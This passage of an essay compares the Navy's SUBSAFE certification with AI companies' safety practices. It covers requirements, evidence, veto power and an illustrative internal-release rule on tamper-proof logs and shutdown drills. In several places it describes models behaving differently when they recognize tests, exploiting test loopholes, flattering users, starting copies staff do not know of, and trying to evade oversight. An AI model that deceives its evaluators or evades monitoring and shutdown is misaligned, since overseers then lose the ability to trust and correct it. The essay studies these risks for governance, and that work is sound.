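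An AI company could name a danger more easily than it could define which parts of its system are relevant to that danger. It could write its own version of SUBSAFE's boundary books for the equipment around a model, such as its accounts, activity logs and shutdown controls. But the model itself does not have separate parts that engineers can certify one at a time, so the whole model would have to be inside the boundary, and any further training would reopen its certification.

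This rule would have applied to the 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI would have had to record the change and show that the new version still met every requirement. That would have helped only if a requirement covered flattery, and OpenAI had none that did at the time.

The purpose can also become too broad. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which deals with defense AI, asks developers to show in a single claim that a system is acceptably safe "within its defined scope" and that it achieves its intended outcomes. SUBSAFE deliberately keeps safety separate from effectiveness, so that nobody can excuse a doubtful weld by pointing out how useful the submarine is.

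### Requirements that developers can meet

There is no agreed standard for how safe an AI model must be. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that governments have not decided how much risk is acceptable, so AI companies have in effect decided for themselves. They contrast this with nuclear power, for which the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people.

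But SUBSAFE involves checking whether a submarine meets each requirement, without estimating the chance of losing it, so it does not depend on a number like Starr's. An AI company could use the same method without waiting for governments to agree on an acceptable risk.

The harder problem is knowing which requirements would make a model safe. Engineers can work out how tough steel must be to survive at a given depth, but nobody knows what test score would show that a model will not deceive its developers. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025) adds that engineers can usually put a limit on how bad a failure could be. A bridge collapse will not kill a billion people, but some leading AI developers talk about human extinction as a possible outcome of AI. These problems are a strong objection to certifying a very capable model as safe, but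 a weaker one to rules about flattery or access to company files.

The requirements do not have to be perfect at the start. In SUBSAFE's first decade, the Navy changed the certification criterion about once every three and a half months. AI companies could revise their rules just as often, but someone other than the manager trying to release the model should decide on the changes. Otherwise, the company could drop any rule the model failed.

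Companies should also avoid rules they already know they can't meet. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or email, and an AI model that reads the text follows them. A company that required its model never to follow such instructions would probably have to keep granting itself waivers, as the space shuttle program did. It could more easily require a person to approve any payment by a model that reads outside email.

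Johann Rehberger, who writes about AI security, compares the industry's attitude to such problems with NASA's "normalization of deviance" before the Challenger accident. NASA had become used to a fault because it had not yet caused a disaster. Willison (2025), who recommended Rehberger's essay, wonders whether anyone will care about prompt injection before it causes serious economic harm.

### Evidence that others can check

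AI companies have many records, including test scores, transcripts and training logs. Many also plan to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Safety cases come from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that they have become prominent in leading developers' policies, but finds significant limitations in how AI alignment researchers have adapted them. Khlaaf and Myers West go further, arguing that the AI industry uses established terms such as "safety case" for much weaker methods.

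Even a good safety case differs from SUBSAFE's objective quality evidence. An inspector can compare a pressure test with the requirement, but someone reading a safety case also has to judge whether the argument is sound. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outside auditors read companies' safety cases together with the raw test results. This would bring AI oversight closer to SUBSAFE's, but there are not yet enough qualified auditors. AI companies would also find it harder to audit each other than Navy shipyards do, because they are usually competitors.

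*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) points out that programmers' tools automatically keep a history of every version. This gives software an advantage over steel, but programmers often record the reasons for a change only in scattered notes, if at all. Naval Reactors (NR) has its engineers write "Why?" documents to record such reasons, and an AI company could start doing the same immediately.

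### Someone who can refuse

A veto requires less knowledge of how a model works than the other three elements do, but Kroll and colleagues list safety reviews without veto power as a common problem in AI. For example, OpenAI released the flattering version of ChatGPT despite its testers' doubts.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how often this happens. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, left risk governance and safety culture out of its description of its members' safeguards. It is unclear whether any leading developer has given someone outside the release team a veto that executives cannot override.

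Large software companies have a partial model for this, site reliability engineering. A company decides in advance how much downtime it will accept. If a service must work 99.9 percent of the time, it can fail for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up this "error budget", the company delays new features. According to Kroll and colleagues, executives can often overrule the engineers, but they have to explain the decision in a review afterward, which discourages them from doing it casually.

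This works partly because downtime is easy to measure and costs the company money. A model's tendency to mislead its developers is much harder to measure, and delaying a release may cost more in the short term than that tendency does.

Appointing an official critic is not enough. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which assigning someone to play devil's advocate had little effect when the rest of the group saw it as just an exercise. Critics need access to the evidence, protection from retaliation and a real chance of changing the decision.

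They may also need support from outside the company when a rival is close behind. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, an online essay, praises NASA for stopping to redesign its spacecraft after the Apollo 1 fire, despite the race to the Moon. The Soviet Union also flew no cosmonauts for 18 months after one died in April 1967, although the essay claims that it did not stop after its own failures. The history is therefore weaker evidence than the essay suggests that stopping helps a country win, but it shows that two rivals can both stop after a fatal accident.

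*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes problems that experts do not know how to solve from those where they broadly agree but organizations have not acted. The lack of a standard for deception is a problem of the first kind, but the lack of a veto is probably one of the second, so a lesson from the Navy could help right away.

### Decades of reactors and months of models

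The Navy has had far longer to learn about its reactors than AI developers have had to learn about their systems. DVIDS's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief* puts the Navy's experience at 273 reactors and more than 7,700 reactor-years, or an average of about 28 years per reactor.

Today's ships all use the same general type of reactor, and Houston groups the fleet into only seven classes. NR also examines used reactor cores in Idaho and compares their performance with their designers' predictions. If a prediction was wrong, NR can correct it while similar cores are still in service.

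AI models change much faster. Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory* reports that the top score on one index of AI ability has changed hands 28 times since early 2023, or about once every seven weeks. The index changed too in September 2026, when its creators added a harder test and rescored the older models. A company may stop using a model before it understands how that model fails.

AI companies can learn quickly about common faults, though. OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users, began withdrawing a version of ChatGPT that flattered users within days. No submarine fleet gets that much feedback so quickly. But such feedback is less useful for rare failures, and it may not apply to the next model.

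A test is also less informative if a model behaves differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. History News Network's *Safety Is Falling Behind Frontier AI Capabilities* describes a report that found models were becoming more aware of tests and exploiting loopholes in them more often. The report concluded that test scores offered weaker assurance than they had a year earlier. Anthropic similarly found traces of grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8.

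A model that recognizes a test could pass it and then behave differently in use. Steel cannot do this, so at Bradken's foundry a person had to falsify the test results. With such a model, everyone involved could record the results honestly, and an auditor who checked the signatures would find nothing wrong.

### Whether these methods need a mature science

Skeptics doubt that AI companies can learn much from organizations like the nuclear Navy. Their best argument comes from a dispute over "high-reliability organizations," researchers' term for groups that do dangerous work with very few serious accidents. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that the original studies covered places such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centers. The researchers in those studies wrote that these organizations had "nearly full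 knowledge of the technical aspects of operations."

Dulac and colleagues think it is much easier to be reliable under those conditions. Air traffic controllers keep planes far apart, so they have time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay flights in bad weather. The space shuttle, by contrast, had more than 4,000 critical components and flew with thousands of waivers on them, and engineers still did not fully understand why it shed foam.

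AI is more like the shuttle in this respect, and may be worse. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* argues that developers cannot list all the ways a general-purpose model might fail, and that a model may get around a safety rule. Developers also can't directly test what would happen if they lost control of a model. The paper therefore calls for research into provably safe AI systems.

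Without that understanding, a company may copy the Navy's paperwork without getting much safety from it. Kroll and colleagues warn that documentation can turn into "expensive but meaningless rituals," a phrase they take from the accounting scholar Michael Power. This can happen in the Navy too, as when Thresher's crew followed procedure and checked that the harmful strainers were in place.

But the skeptics' argument applies less well to SUBSAFE. The early studies of aircraft carriers were about landing planes, not certifying hulls or designing reactors. Leveson, one of the skeptics, has written approvingly of SUBSAFE. And the Navy created the program without knowing for certain what had sunk Thresher.

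Dulac and colleagues note that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. An AI company can likewise keep an older version of its model ready, as OpenAI did, without knowing what will go wrong with the new one. This helps only while the company still controls the computers the model runs on.

Reporting incidents, protecting dissent and separating powers do not require a complete theory of how AI works. A tester can report strange behavior without being able to explain it. A company can promise not to punish the tester, and can let someone who is not responsible for the launch date decide how to respond. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that AI researchers should adopt the constant attention to failure found in high-reliability organizations.

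Supporters also reply that these organizations do change. *Innovation and safety in high-risk organizations* (Oxford University Press, 2014) uses the nuclear Navy as an example of an organization that must keep innovating while avoiding accidents. Its claim that the Navy's nuclear ships visit crowded ports without any controversy goes too far, because New Zealand has banned such ships since 1987. The Navy also innovates slowly, as its long work on the Columbia-class reactor shows.

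Supporters of the naval methods are right to value reporting, dissent and separation of powers, and AI companies could adopt these practices now. But the practices cannot certify a model as safe, as skeptics point out, because they depend on somebody noticing a problem, and a capable model might hide one.

Kroll and colleagues focus on AI systems already in use and think speculation about AGI distracts from them. They do not try to settle how to control a future AGI, so their evidence is more useful for improving today's companies than for judging whether the same methods would be enough for an AGI project.

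Kroll and colleagues, writing about AI, also get the naval record wrong. They call Scorpion the only ship covered by SUBSAFE to have been lost in an accident, but the Navy had not certified it. Its loss still supports their point about the danger of rushing. An AI company might make a similar mistake by letting one urgent release skip the usual review.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* suggests that submarine programs sometimes use probabilities to judge new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries. The battery example comes from a study of fires on conventional submarines, and SUBSAFE does not cover fire, so the example is poor evidence that SUBSAFE accepts weaker proof for unfamiliar technology. When the Navy introduced computer-controlled steering, it wrote a new manual modeled on SUBSAFE.

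### An illustration: releasing a model for internal use

Suppose an AI company wants its own programmers to use a new model before the public can. It might set a rule like this invented one: "The model must be unable to change or delete the records of its actions, and staff must be able to stop every running copy within five minutes."

The rule has a narrow purpose, which is to let people see what the model did and stop it. The boundary would include the model, its accounts, the system that keeps the records and the controls that stop it. The company might ask for this evidence:

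| Evidence | Who signs | Could the model's behavior make it misleading? |
|---|---|---|
| A digital fingerprint showing that the tested version is the one the company will release | The engineer who ran the tests | No |
| A list of every account and permission the model has | A security engineer | No |
| Attempts by people using the model's accounts to change the records | A tester from another team | No |
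| A timed drill to stop every copy | The operations manager | Yes, if it has started copies that staff do not know about |
| Attempts by the model, on instruction, to change the records | A tester from another team | Yes, if it does not really try |

The release manager would collect the evidence. A technical authority, whose pay did not depend on the launch date, would decide whether the rule had been met. A separate safety office would check the signatures and repeat some of the tests, because signed records can be false, as Bradken's were. Either the technical authority or the safety office could stop the release. If the drill took seven minutes, the manager would have to fix the problem or ask the technical authority for an exception.

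A classified project could publish this whole procedure, because it reveals nothing about how the project trained its model. Another company could adopt it with a few changes.

The naval approach starts to fail if the model is better than its testers at finding flaws in software. Seawater presses on every joint of a submarine but doesn't search for the weakest one. A model could search for weaknesses, and its testers could try every method they know and still miss the one it would use.

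The pattern fits even less well if the company adds a second rule, that the model must not try to avoid human oversight. Suppose testers give the model 3,000 tasks and never catch it trying. If the tests are like real work and would reveal every attempt, the company can be 95 percent confident that the model tries on fewer than about one in 1,000 tasks. But if the company's programmers give it 100,000 tasks a day, that could still mean up to about 100 attempts a day. The limit may also be wrong if the model can tell tests from real work.

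The speed of AI development is also a problem. Computers could repeat many of the checks overnight whenever the model changed, but the people responsible for signing off would need time to understand the results. If new versions arrived every few weeks, those people might start approving them out of habit.

The technical authority could honestly certify that the model met the first rule in every test people had thought of, but nobody could certify that it met the second. If the company still wanted to use the model, it would have to limit what the model could access, as it would for a new employee it did not yet trust.
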